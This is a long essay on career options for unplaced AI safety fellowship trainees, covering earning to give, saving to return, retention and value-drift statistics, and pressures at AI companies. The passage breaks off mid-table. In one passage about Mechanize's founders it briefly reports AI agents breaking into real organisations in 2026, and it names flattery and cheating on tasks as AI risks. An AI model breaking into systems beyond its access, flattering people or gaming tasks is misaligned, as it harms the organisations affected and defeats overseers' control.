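Earning to give began as career advice for people who could earn far more than a charity would pay them. The donor's work doesn't need to do any good in itself, provided it does little harm. Her impact depends on how much she gives and what the money changes.

A software engineer who earns $300,000 a year at an ordinary technology firm and donates 30% gives $90,000. In autumn 2026, MATS gives each fellow $5,000 a month as a stipend and $8,000 a month for computing. At $13,000 a month, her donation covers about three fellows for the full ten weeks, although housing, meals, travel and staff would add a good deal to the bill. If she is American, already itemises her deductions and saves an average of 32% in tax on the deductible part of her gift, which is everything above 0.5% of her income, the gift costs her about $62,000.

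If 2,000 or more people finish fellowships each year and compete for perhaps 500 research posts, one person's donation that funds three more fellows adds applicants without adding posts. One of the three might get a job, but probably by displacing someone else. The donor would have paid for some research during the fellowship and perhaps slightly better hires, but three more people would be disappointed.

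Training helps when employers have vacancies they can't fill, so a course for research managers or security engineers could be worth paying for. Programmes do get people into the field, and Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core safety organisations after its programmes. But Kairos already has $50 million for two years, and $90,000 would add less than 0.4% to one year's share. In a September 2026 essay in EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*, Laura Thomas-Walters argued that nobody had run the study that would show whether talent programmes work.

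The same money could instead help fund a new post. A generalist at the bottom of Kairos's pay range earns $105,000. If payroll taxes, benefits and office space add 30%, the post costs $136,500 a year, and the engineer's gift covers nearly eight months of it. Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial site whose figures are only a rough guide, puts entry-level safety salaries at $70,000 to $110,000. At $70,000 plus the same 30%, her gift would pay for almost exactly one junior employee.

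Few donors earn $300,000, so this table also shows what smaller gifts would buy:

| Salary and share donated | Yearly gift | Fellow-months at MATS | Months of a $105,000 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000, 10% | $12,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| $200,000, 20% | $40,000 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| $300,000, 30% | $90,000 | 6.9 | 7.9 |

The two purchases cost about the same per month, but only the post gives someone a job. The donor still needs to find an organisation with a senior person free to supervise a junior hire. An employer short of supervisors might benefit more from help with a research manager's salary.

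A post also needs funding every year, so an organisation would be unwise to hire someone on the strength of one gift. It would have reason to doubt a promise of more, since only about 30% of people who pledge to give away 10% of their income still record donations after five years with Giving What We Can, the charity that runs the pledge. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimates that the average pledger donates about $100,000 between signing and retirement. The engineer in the example would have to give that much roughly every 13 months, which makes her a very unusual donor. A trainee who expects to match her should probably check their own savings record first.

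Giving looks best when the donor had no safety job to turn down. Someone who declined an offer in order to donate would give up a year of her own safety work to fund two-thirds of a year of somebody else's. That could still be worthwhile if the runner-up for the job were nearly as good as she is, but if she were much better, she should take the job.

### Whether small gifts still matter

The biggest change for small donors in 2026 was the wealth of AI company staff. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic listed its shares in November at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the valuations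 of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving.

Much of that will go to other causes, including global health and animal welfare. But if AI safety received only 1% of Ransohoff's figure, it would get $370 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025. A gift of $90,000 to a large, popular organisation would hardly matter beside that sum.

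But the money is far from certain. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, in Dagens PS, notes that the founders can withdraw their pledges, and that the share price fell below its starting level within days of the listing, leaving the company worth just over $1 trillion. If both valuations count shares in the same way, the founders' pledge had lost almost a third of its value. Spending it well will also take time. "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard," Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy says in KSL's copy of the same article.

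So small donors may briefly have more influence than they will later. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who has given away a large part of his income for years, argues in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that money is likely to achieve much more before the Anthropic donors start giving. He regrets not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it. A $90,000 gift increases a project's $1 million budget by 9%, but adds less than 1% once new donors have raised that budget to $10 million.

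*We need unhobbled donors* makes a similar case and suggests where individuals have an advantage over large funders:

- They can act quickly. Good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision, and $90,000 would pay two founders at Kairos's lowest generalist rate, with overheads, for almost four months.
- Some organisations need money from people with no connection to AI companies. METR, for example, can't accept a grant from the OpenAI Foundation.
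- American law limits a donor to $7,000 per political candidate, so a candidate gains more from many small donors than from one very rich one.
- Gifts to organisations that lobby without restriction aren't tax-deductible, which puts off many large donors.

The essay's writer works on AI safety communications and policy and might benefit from such gifts. They are confident that donors should give sooner but less sure how much sooner. They wrote before Anthropic announced its listing, so some of the wealth is now closer than they expected. Employees may not have to wait until spring, because they could borrow against future gifts or agree to repay another donor's cause later.

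A former trainee who has spent three months in an office with other fellows also has the advantage of knowing which of them work well, while a grantmaker may have only a proposal to read. A May 2026 essay on EA Forum's list calls AI safety "extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers", so a donor who can judge a few people herself saves grantmakers time as well as providing money. She should still ask someone else to check her choice, because it is easy to overrate a friend. If she wants a tax deduction in the United States, she may also need a charity to receive the money.

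On balance, small donations still matter in 2026 if the donor gives early and chooses something large funders can't or won't support. The case for giving small sums to a well-known training programme is much weaker, and it will probably weaken further when Anthropic's staff can sell their shares.

### Giving money away or saving it to return

A trainee who gives money away has less to live on if she later tries to return to safety work. The $90,000 in the example would support her for 18 months at the MATS stipend rate. If she expects to return within a few years, she may do more good by saving most of it for a long job search, unpaid research or a large pay cut.

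In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), Kaufman explains that he and his wife had given away half their income since 2014 but raised this to 81% in 2025 because they think this is a critical time for preventing disaster from AI. His budget shows $142,488 in donations and $72,000 withdrawn from ordinary savings, although the household was still adding to its pension savings. In the comments on another copy of the post, one reader was uneasy about having much less saved for retirement, and another suggested a combined target for giving and saving.

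Saving and donating at the same time suits an unplaced trainee well. She could save 20% of her income for a return to the field and donate 10%, then give away the savings if she decides not to go back. She would lose the benefit of donating those savings before the new money arrives, but she would not have to decide at 26 whether her research career was over.

### What keeps the door open

Experience outside the field can make someone more employable in it. In BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers at more than ten safety organisations most wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. Candidates could show this through years of professional experience or a few impressive projects. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* adds that the best candidates for senior management and operations jobs are often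 later in their careers.

In recent job advertisements collected by Lateral Workshop, Apollo Research wanted a head of communications with at least seven or eight years of senior experience, and Encode, a policy organisation, wanted a chief operating officer with closer to ten. A trainee who spends her late twenties and early thirties managing people elsewhere could qualify for jobs like these, which no fellowship would prepare her for.

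She would also know things that most experienced applicants don't. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* describes people who take an introductory course, apply for very selective jobs and are rejected early because they lack a working knowledge of the field and its priorities. A former fellow already has much of this knowledge, as well as former colleagues who can vouch for her. She could lose both if she doesn't keep them up. For example, a mentor who hasn't heard from her in six years can't say much about what she is like now.

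Technical knowledge fades too. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes its writer's one worry when he gave up, which was that he would forget machine learning for the third time. The Canadian policy graduate struggled to stay motivated and fell behind on new research within a year. Reading for a few hours a week won't keep a researcher up to date with the newest work, but it can keep her from having to start again as a beginner. Small projects help more, because they give her something recent to show and a reason to talk to people in the field.

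A former trainee's salary may make it harder for her to return to AI safety than her skills do. After ten years on a high income, with an expensive house and children settled in a city with no safety organisations, she may be unable to accept an ordinary nonprofit job, however much she still wants one. Living on less than she earns makes a return possible, even if she never writes research code again.

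Experience from outside the field doesn't always help a trainee return. Three organisations interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had trouble interpreting credentials from other fields. One applicant with about 15 years in digital products found that employers couldn't see how to use those skills. A public health worker with over 20 years in the field said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI work, which she thought was plainly wrong about public health. A trainee who hopes to return is therefore better off choosing outside work that safety employers already recognise, such as security, operations or running a research team.

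### People who came late or came back

It is hard to find clear cases of unplaced trainees who left the field for years and then got a safety job. The closest examples show only parts of that path.

Alex Irpan worked on robotics for eight years before joining Google DeepMind's safety team in 2024. In *Switching to AI Safety* (2024), he says he had thought about the move three years earlier. Neither the eight years of other technical work nor the delay ruled him out. But he was one of the most senior members of his robotics team and moved within the same company, so his experience doesn't show that a software engineer at a bank could do the same.

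Kaufman moved from donating to direct work. According to his list of posts, he left Google in June 2022 for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that looks for early signs of new pandemics. He had been giving away half his income for eight years, so someone who earns to give can stay close enough to a cause to work on it later. But his new field was biosecurity, where his programming skills may have been scarcer than in AI safety.

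One man made a smaller return. Seven months after announcing his departure in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, he began coordinating applications for AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, and did so for about four months. The work suited him because he was organised and knew the field, and it didn't require the mathematics he lacked. Someone who leaves research may find it easier to come back as an organiser than as a researcher.

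These three cases don't show how likely people who leave are to return. Someone who meant to come back but never did may not notice when she gave up.

### Programmes for experienced people

Until recently, nearly all of the field's training was for students and recent graduates. In September 2026, Lateral Workshop held a weekend in Berkeley for mid- and late-career professionals. It covered travel, food and accommodation, introduced participants to people from safety organisations, and promised online support afterwards. Applicants needed a working knowledge of AI safety and clear evidence of excelling in their current jobs. A former trainee who had spent five or ten years in other work could meet both requirements.

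More than 700 people applied, and the organisers rejected most of them even after expanding the event. Jacob Brinton, one of the two organisers, writes in *Lateral Workshop applications* that most unsuccessful applicants had not absorbed the field's priorities. He and his colleagues interviewed nearly everyone who could explain those priorities clearly. They also valued signs of commitment that required sacrifice, such as running a Saturday reading group or taking time off work to study. The habits that keep a former trainee's knowledge fresh could therefore also help her return to the field.

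The workshop may not be running when she needs it. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes it as a project by two members of a three-month residency, and *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* warned in August that it might never run again. The organisers have invited people to register interest in future events. It is too early to know whether the first participants found jobs.

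Brinton's list of alternatives includes free career advice from several organisations, a six-week online programme for experienced professionals, week-long courses for security specialists, and BlueDot grants that help people pay for a career change. In London, LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* offers meetings and shared working sessions where mid-career professionals can test their fit on real problems. A trainee with a full-time job could try one of these before resigning, and keep her salary while she finds out whether anyone wants her skills.

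However, more workshops won't create jobs. If 700 experienced people want to enter the field and only a few organisations can employ them, a programme for returners could leave many older applicants waiting for jobs, as the fellowships do with their trainees.

### Leaving for good or waiting outside

Someone who plans to return to safety work has to keep up her reading, projects and contacts. Four hours a week for five years comes to 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. If returning would lead to five years in a safety role, that time is well spent only if it raises her chance of returning by more than ten percentage points. It may easily do so if she has a record of strong applications and is building a scarce skill, but it may not if she has never had an interview and is working in an unrelated field.

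When she expects powerful AI to arrive also matters. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that it will become increasingly hard to bring in new people in time for them to contribute. Someone who expects powerful AI by 2030 has little reason to plan a return in 2034, and might do better to donate now or make one more serious attempt at a safety job. Waiting looks much better to someone who expects it later. A sudden rise in funding could also lead employers to hire people they had narrowly turned down, if they were still interested and easy to find.

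Waiting also harms a trainee's personal life in ways that the hours don't measure. If she treats every other job as temporary, she may turn down promotions, avoid moving in with a partner and feel guilty about each evening she doesn't spend on AI. If she left because she burned out, an open-ended duty to return could prolong the burnout. She would probably be better off leaving completely, and she would still have some of her old contacts and skills if she wanted to come back in a few years.

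For most others, waiting for a safety role makes sense if it takes little money or effort and has a time limit. A trainee could commit fully to her new job, save a year's living costs and stay in touch with two or three people whose work she respects. Once a year she could apply for one post that suits what she has learned since she left. If three or four applications lead to no interviews, she can stop saving for a return and decide whether to donate what she has saved.

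## Whether commitment lasts outside a safety job

A trainee who plans to return to safety work assumes that she will still want to, but her confidence is a poor guide. Joey Savoie, who had worked for four organisations in the effective altruism movement, talked to many acquaintances whose involvement had faded, and most had once been very sure it would last. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. Their movement overlaps with AI safety and is the source of most of the data on how long this kind of commitment lasts.

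### What counts as losing commitment

Suppose a trainee takes a job at a bank and five years later has nothing to do with AI safety. She may have gradually stopped caring, which is value drift. She may have dropped out of the community because she found the events tedious, but still donate every year. She may have reread the arguments and concluded that the danger is small. Or she may care as much as ever but have found no safety employer who wants her.

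Only value drift is clearly a reason she should have avoided the bank. If she changed her mind on good evidence, she did what anyone should do. If she lost the chance to act, the field needs more jobs rather than more loyal people. But all four can look the same from the outside.

In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie (2018) counted any noticeable fall in someone's overall involvement as drift, but not a move from one cause to another. One reader objected that this mixes people who care less with people who find it harder to act, for example because they have moved to a city with nobody to work with. Savoie agreed that these are very different groups and suggested separating "value change" from "action change".

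The same reader thought that people's actions usually change before their values, because people work out what they value partly from what they do. If so, an unplaced trainee who took a sales job would lose her commitment because she was doing nothing about AI risk, not because of the job itself. A few hours of safety work a week would then be more useful than a firm resolution. This is only a plausible hypothesis, since the reader was recalling a finding from psychology without citing a study.

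Other people's assumptions can also push someone out. The reader had recently had a baby and found that acquaintances assumed she no longer wanted an ambitious career. People in the movement often share opportunities informally, so they may not mention them to someone they think has lost interest. The same could happen to a safety trainee who is working at a bank.

*Retention in EA* (West, 2021) reports the views of about 20 people who knew the subject well, mostly local group organisers, on why members leave. The main reasons they gave were an inability to contribute, a poor cultural fit or personal conflict, major life events such as moving or having a child, and burnout. None of these has to involve a change of values, and the first describes an unplaced trainee's position almost exactly.

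### The founders of Mechanize

Three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures and forecasts AI progress, are the hardest case to classify. In April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil started Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn to do people's jobs. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022, and Fortune reported that the director of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor.

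In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, the company's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), said they wanted to make the complete automation of labour possible as soon as they could. They called the market "absurdly large" because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year.

They gave fuller reasons that October in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). Inventors often make the same discovery independently once the necessary knowledge exists. For example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Societies have also failed to suppress technologies that give a quick and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons. The founders conclude that AI that can replace human workers is inevitable, so the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it. They want to hasten it because they expect it to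 bring great wealth and medical cures that could extend billions of lives.

Even if AI is inevitable, that alone doesn't justify hurrying to build it. The founders accept that societies can sometimes delay a technology, and a delay would be valuable if it gave researchers time to make AI safe. Their case for hurrying therefore depends on the danger being small. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they argue that the best-known argument that AI will cause human extinction relies on parables and makes no predictions testable on today's models. They also think AI will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, so developers will have time to notice and correct problems, as the makers of cars and planes did.

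The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are mixed evidence on this. The founders had given flattery and cheating on tasks as examples of the most plausible risks, and breaking into real organisations is much worse. But the companies discovered the break-ins and tightened their controls, roughly as the founders had predicted.

Whether the three lost their commitment depends on what it was to begin with. Some people who discussed the launch doubted that Epoch had ever been a safety organisation. Barnett was already arguing against the usual case for AI risk a year before Mechanize existed. In an April 2024 entry in his discussion thread, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he listed ideas that made him more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation. So his stake in the company can't explain where those views came from, though it could make them harder to give up.

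One critic found a 2023 comment in which Barnett said it would be "very bad" for AI to gradually take control from humans. Barnett replied that he had chosen his words poorly. He objected to AI seizing power by force, but thought a peaceful and lawful transfer would probably be good, or at least neutral. He also said that his views had changed on factual and moral questions, though less than the critic supposed. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he writes that he still considers himself an effective altruist and supports most of the movement's principles.

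By his own account, Barnett changed his mind but kept most of his values. Even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the founders' beliefs are wrong, writes in *You Better Mechanize* that starting the company follows from those beliefs. Critics can still suspect that money or status influenced which arguments convinced the founders, but nobody can settle that from the founders' published statements.

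Retention figures could also miss the outcome that worries safety funders most, a committed and capable person who now works to speed AI up. Under the most widely used definition, people are dropouts only if they have left the community and also stopped doing work it considers valuable. Barnett was still taking part in the community's debates, so he might not count as a dropout.

### What the retention samples found

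Savoie's figures are the best known. He listed people he had met in his first year in the movement, about five years earlier, and sorted them into two groups by how committed they were. The more committed group gave half their income or did something similar, such as working long hours for a charity. The other group gave about a tenth or did something similar. He included only people he had kept in touch with well enough to know what they were doing.

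Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on ‘value drift’*, collected this and several other samples:

| Sample | People | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's acquaintances giving about 50% | 16 | 5 years | 7 fell away (44%) |
| Savoie's acquaintances giving about 10% | 22 | 5 years | 14 fell away (64%) |
| Early team at the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 years | 3 dropped out, 2 more cut back |
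| Everyone at a 2014 retreat | 69 | 6 years | about 10 dropped out (14%) |
| Speakers at that retreat | 24 | 6 years | 1 dropped out (4%) |
| Staff at that retreat | 14 | 6 years | none dropped out, 2 became less involved |
| Movement-wide EA Survey | about 1,500 | 4 years | about 40% gone |
| People who made big career changes after advice from 80,000 Hours | about 27 | about 2 years | none dropped out |

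The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Savoie counted people who cut back, and about three-quarters of the seven who fell away from the top group had moved down to giving about 10%, so only about two of the 16 left entirely. In the retreat sample, Todd and his colleagues counted someone as still involved if she was doing at least as much as giving away 10% of her income. By that measure, a person who had planned a career in AI safety but ended up donating 10% of a bank salary would not count as a dropout. Savoie's measure is more relevant to a trainee who intends to return to research.

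The samples are also tiny. At 95% confidence, with one dropout among 24 speakers, the true rate for people like them could be as high as about 21%, and with seven out of 16, it could be as low as 20%. So the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The EA Survey covers far more people but doesn't follow individuals. About 1,500 people answered in 2014, and in 2018 only 885 respondents said they had joined by 2014. Rethink Priorities notes in *EA Survey 2018* that some of those 885 may never have answered the earlier survey, which would hide some departures. On the other hand, some people may have stopped answering surveys while still caring about the cause, which would exaggerate departures. Tracking respondents by email address suggested that only about 16% remained after four or five years, but this counts everyone who changed address as having left.

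One reader of Todd's review pooled the samples of known size and estimated an average dropout rate of 23% over five years, with a 90% interval from 5% to 41%. Todd objected to combining groups with such different levels of involvement. The reader accepted that there was no single true rate and modeled highly engaged people separately from the rest. One version of the model gave 7% for the highly engaged and 38% for everyone else. The estimates depended heavily on the choice of model, but the gap between the two groups was large in every version.

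### What the estimates mean for a career plan

Todd's own estimates also rise steeply as engagement falls. He thinks friends and colleagues in the movement are probably the biggest factor keeping people involved. His figures cover anyone whose involvement decreases, including some who don't leave entirely.

They can be combined with the earlier calculation about career capital. Suppose a trainee has 15 useful years left and spends the first five in a job that contributes nothing to safety. If she is certain to return, her later work has to be 50% better to make up for the lost years. If there is a chance that she won't return, it has to be better still:

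| Todd's group | Involvement decreases within five years | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged, enthusiastic and socially integrated (about 500 people) | 10% | 67% |
| The 2,000 or so most engaged people | 20% | 88% |
| Keen on the ideas but not very socially integrated | 30% | 114% |
| Has pledged 10% of income but is not otherwise involved | 40% | 150% |

The last column is too pessimistic because it counts everyone whose involvement decreases as lost to safety work, and because it assumes the trainee would have stayed in a safety job for all 15 years if she had got one. It also doesn't apply directly to an unplaced trainee, who has no safety job to give up. But the table shows how much the case for a long detour depends on who is taking it. A detour that makes sense for someone with many friends in the field may not make sense for someone who mostly reads about it online.

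Todd expects people who have stayed for five years to be less likely to leave in the next five. In his example for the most engaged group, 10% leave in the first five years, 7% of the remainder leave in the next five, and 15% of the rest leave over the following 20. About 84% would remain after ten years and 71% after 30. Someone with a 40-year career ahead would stay involved for about 30 years on average.

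From these numbers, Todd expected much of the most engaged members' impact to come from work they do 15 or more years from now. That favours building skills early, but nobody had followed members for close to 30 years. Most members were under 35 in 2020, so the samples included few people who had been through middle age. If 40% left every five years instead, fewer than 5% would remain after 30 years. That estimate is surely too low for committed people, because departures seem to become rarer with time.

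### Newer figures

The closest check on Todd's estimates came a year later. *Some 2021 CEA retention statistics* looked at 129 people who had attended an online conference and taken significant action, and found that about six (4.7%) had actually left over roughly a year. At that rate, 21% would leave over five years, almost exactly Todd's figure for the 2,000 most engaged people. But with so few departures, the true five-year rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 40%.

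Figures for donors have got worse. Todd's figure of 40% for people who had only made the pledge looks optimistic, since only about 30% of pledgers still record donations after five years. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* also says that people are giving up the pledge faster than the charity had thought.

Members can donate without reporting it. In the comments on *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, one member describes keeping the pledge for ten years while hardly reporting anything. The real dropout rate must therefore be below 70%, but nobody knows by how much.

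Todd had warned that his data came from a period without a major scandal. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed amid accusations of fraud. *Updates on community health survey results* reports that a survey soon afterwards found members less satisfied than before, though still positive overall. The survey didn't measure retention, and the people most upset by the scandal may have stopped answering the movement's surveys.

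### Why unplaced trainees may be different

Most of the people in the samples with the lowest dropout rates had jobs in the movement. In 2020, 20 of the 24 retreat speakers and 12 of the 14 staff were working at effective altruism organisations. Unplaced trainees don't have such a job, which would give them colleagues who care about the same problem and a salary that doesn't depend on caring less about it. The people in these samples may have stayed in their jobs because they were committed, but working in the movement may also have helped sustain their commitment.

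Some retention estimates count a person's job as evidence of commitment. *Estimates of highly engaged EA retention*, as quoted in a reader's comment, automatically classed people as highly engaged if they still worked at a related organisation or received a community-building grant, and applied a further check to everyone else. This method would count someone who had lost interest but kept such a job as retained, and might miss a committed trainee working at a bank.

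Todd's review was more flexible. According to a reply in the comments, someone who took a different job to do good would not count as a dropout in any of its samples unless the choice looked "horribly misguided". That rule works well enough for a civil servant or an economist, but it doesn't help classify a trainee who has taken a capabilities role to build her skills, because people in AI safety disagree about whether that choice is misguided.

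Evidence from an older movement may be closer to the trainee's situation. In 1964, US civil rights groups recruited students for Freedom Summer, an unpaid project in which volunteers faced severe violence. *Retention in EA* reports that about 20 years later, 48% of those who took part were active in some social movement, compared with 33% of those who had applied but withdrawn beforehand.

Taking part may have strengthened the volunteers' commitment, or those who withdrew may have been less committed from the start. Either way, a third of the people who never went were still activists two decades later. Most unplaced trainees did not withdraw by choice, so more of them might stay committed. But the activists had many movements to join in their own towns, while a trainee who wants to work on AI safety may have to move to London or San Francisco.

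The same article's comparison with church youth groups shows that the measured loss of commitment depends heavily on the threshold researchers choose. In one study, 42% of the most engaged teenagers no longer reported high involvement when surveyed later, but only 8% had fallen below moderate involvement. If a safety programme asked its alumni whether they "still care about AI risk", most would probably say yes. The programme would learn more by asking whether they had applied for a safety role in the past year.

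Recent fellows probably start out as engaged as the people in Todd's second group, since they got through a very selective application process and spent months working with other fellows. Without a job in the field, they may gradually become more like those in his third or fourth. A dropout rate of 20% to 40% over five years would therefore be a reasonable guess, but no programme has published figures to confirm it.

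### Pressure to stay at an AI company

A trainee who takes a job at a bank might become less committed because she is away from the subject. At a frontier AI company, she would hear about AI all day, but mostly from people who have decided that building it is a good idea. Several people warned 80,000 Hours that employees can change their minds simply because of the people around them. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely because the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously. It also notes that colleagues may have good arguments, which would improve the employee's beliefs.

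Most staff are honest when they describe the good their company does, but companies tend to employ people who believe in their decisions. A new employee could hear the same view from 20 colleagues and mistake it for 20 independent opinions. If values follow actions, her own work would also push her toward that view. After two years of making a model faster, she would find it painful to conclude that faster models are dangerous.

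Pay gives her another reason to stay. AI companies usually include shares in their offers, and these often *vest* over several years, which means that she comes to own them in stages and loses any unvested shares when she leaves. Suppose she receives $400,000 in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she resigns after one year, she gives up $300,000, or five years of income at the MATS stipend rate. If the share price has tripled by then, she gives up $900,000.

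So resigning costs her more money as the company succeeds, which may be when she has most reason to worry about what it is building. She can keep vested shares when she leaves, so they don't discourage her from resigning in the same way. But they still give her a financial interest in the company, and 80,000 Hours warns that a government or an independent evaluator might hesitate to hire someone with such an interest. Selling the shares would help, if the company's rules allow it.

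Exit agreements can restrict what people say after they leave a company. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their equity. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. The agreements also make the historical record less reliable, because some people who left OpenAI over safety before 2024 may have kept quiet about their reasons.

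OpenAI's board crisis in autumn 2023 shows how strongly staff can side with their company. The nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. Altman had seemed willing to take them to Microsoft, where OpenAI's mission would no longer have bound them. The episode is weak evidence of value drift, since many employees may never have worried about AI risk, and some may have thought the board was wrong.

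### Resignations and the 2026 letter

Some people at AI companies keep their convictions. Seven OpenAI employees left in 2021 to found Anthropic, partly because of differences over safety. In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned over a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly did not provide it. The company dissolved the team after the resignations.

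80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says dozens of current and former employees of frontier companies have now used their position to influence how AI develops. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project. Other OpenAI employees stayed and raised concerns about the company's political activities, which led it to clarify its position and make some commitments.

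These examples show that a job at an AI company doesn't always weaken a person's commitment, but they are weak evidence about ordinary jobs. The superalignment team, Leung and Kokotajlo all worked on safety, governance or policy, so thinking about risk was part of their work. Product engineers who gradually lose interest in safety don't resign in protest, and newspapers don't report that they stayed. 80,000 Hours also uses its list to encourage readers to seek its career advice, so it has no reason to include disappointing cases.

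In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees, gathered more than 1,100 signatures. That is far more people than have resigned publicly, and it suggests that working at an AI company doesn't stop people from speaking up. Staff in ordinary jobs can also sign without giving up their salaries or shares.

The letter can't show whether commitment lasts, because nobody knows what the signers believed when they were hired. Suppose 300 of them arrived determined to work on safety. If 400 people arrived with that aim, three-quarters were still willing to say so in public, but if 3,000 did, only a tenth signed. Other signers may never have thought about the risks until they saw the newest models at work, which would suggest that a job at an AI company can make people more worried.

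A signature is also a much weaker commitment than a change of career. Someone might support a slower pace for the whole industry and still want to spend the next ten years building models. Some who didn't sign may have feared for their jobs or disliked the wording.

Training programmes could use the letter to study value drift among their alumni. If the signers' names are available, MATS could check which of its alumni at AI companies signed and compare that with what they wrote in their original applications. It would also need to contact the alumni who didn't sign. Even a small study like this would be better evidence of value drift than the total number of signatures.

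### Whether the safeguards work

The usual advice to people who join an AI company is to keep friends outside it, save enough money to leave, and decide in advance what would make them quit. 80,000 Hours also suggests that researchers and engineers spend some of their working time with a safety-focused group. This advice is sensible, but no published study seems to compare employees who followed it with similar employees who didn't.

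Of the things that might sustain a trainee's commitment, friends outside her company have the best indirect evidence. In Todd's samples, people with close social ties to the movement were much less likely to leave it. However, people who are losing interest also stop seeing their friends in the movement, so the ties may partly result from commitment. Friends are most likely to help if they know enough about AI to disagree with her and don't own shares in her company.

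A trainee with savings can afford to resign but may not want to. Savoie worries that people whose motives weaken will spend their savings on a fancier wedding or a bigger house. He recommends a donor-advised fund, an account from which money can only go to charity. The fund protects the money but can't pay a trainee's rent if she resigns. A trainee who fears her commitment will fade could keep a year's living costs in ordinary savings and put what she intends to donate in the fund.

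Savoie also recommends gaining experience in ways that do some good immediately, or that make it harder to drift into unrelated work. By that standard, a security or evaluation job is a safer choice than a product role, because the skills it builds make it easier to return to safety work. But a narrow career leaves a trainee with fewer options if she changes her mind for good reasons.

A trainee's written condition for quitting needs to be specific enough for someone else to judge. "I'll leave if the company becomes irresponsible" is of little use because her idea of what is irresponsible may change along with her colleagues'. "I'll leave by January 2029 if I have applied to the safety team twice and been refused" is much better. A condition based on the company's own safety policy is weaker than it looks, because the company can rewrite the policy. She could give her written condition to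 a friend and agree to discuss it every six months.

She should also write down what she believes about the risks and what evidence would change her mind. If she decides three years later that AI is safer than she thought, she and her friend can check whether that evidence has appeared. She could still change her mind, but the record would help her tell a good reason from a convenient one. Barnett's old posts happened to serve a similar purpose, since his critics could compare them with what he wrote after founding a company.

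The closest thing to evidence about testing a commitment comes from donors. Giving What We Can finds that people who try a temporary pledge before pledging 10% of their income keep the full pledge for much longer than average. But they chose the trial themselves, so they may just be more careful people. It would still be reasonable for a trainee to test a habit, such as four hours of safety work a week, before relying on it to keep her committed for five years.

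A trial of the safeguards would be possible but slow. Todd's ideal study would identify people in advance, record whatever might predict dropping out, and follow up thoroughly after five years. A programme could build on this by arranging regular conversations with a mentor for a randomly chosen half of the trainees who join AI companies. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in dropout from 40% to 20%, it would need about 80 people in each half. Christopher Clay's estimate implies that only about 29 of the 647 fellowship alumni he traced were at frontier companies outside the safety teams, so several programmes would have to take part for some years to find enough people.

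## How much capabilities labour safety training supplies

A trainee who loses interest in safety, or never finds a safety role, may end up building more powerful AI with skills that safety donors paid for. Judging by published figures, between 1% and 10% of fellowship graduates do capabilities work or something close to it. Whether training is harmful depends at least as much on how much good the other graduates do as on this percentage.

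### The counts

The lowest figure comes from the 2024 MATS survey, in which one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) was working or interning on AI capabilities and 35 had jobs in alignment. If three of the 85 alumni who didn't reply were also doing capabilities work, counting them would cut the ratio of alignment to capabilities from 35:1 to about 9:1.

Christopher Clay estimates that about 4.5% of the 647 people he traced, or around 30, work at a frontier AI company outside the safety teams. That figure includes people in product roles and perhaps some in security or policy, but it leaves out people who do capabilities work elsewhere, such as at a start-up that builds practice tasks for AI agents. One reader called the missing breakdown by company and role the biggest unanswered question about the data, and Clay offered to look at it again.

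The newest figure is also the least favourable to MATS. A commenter on Asya Bergal's March 2026 essay, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, wrote that alumni held safety and capabilities roles in a ratio of 8:1. The commenter refers to "our alumni" and so presumably works at MATS. The ratio came from longitudinal data, which follow the same people over time, but the commenter didn't define either kind of role or give the number of people covered. If 80% of alumni work in safety, as MATS has said, 8:1 implies that 10% are in capabilities, or about 45 of some 450 people.

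| Count | People covered | Outside safety | Safety workers for each one |
|---|---|---|---|
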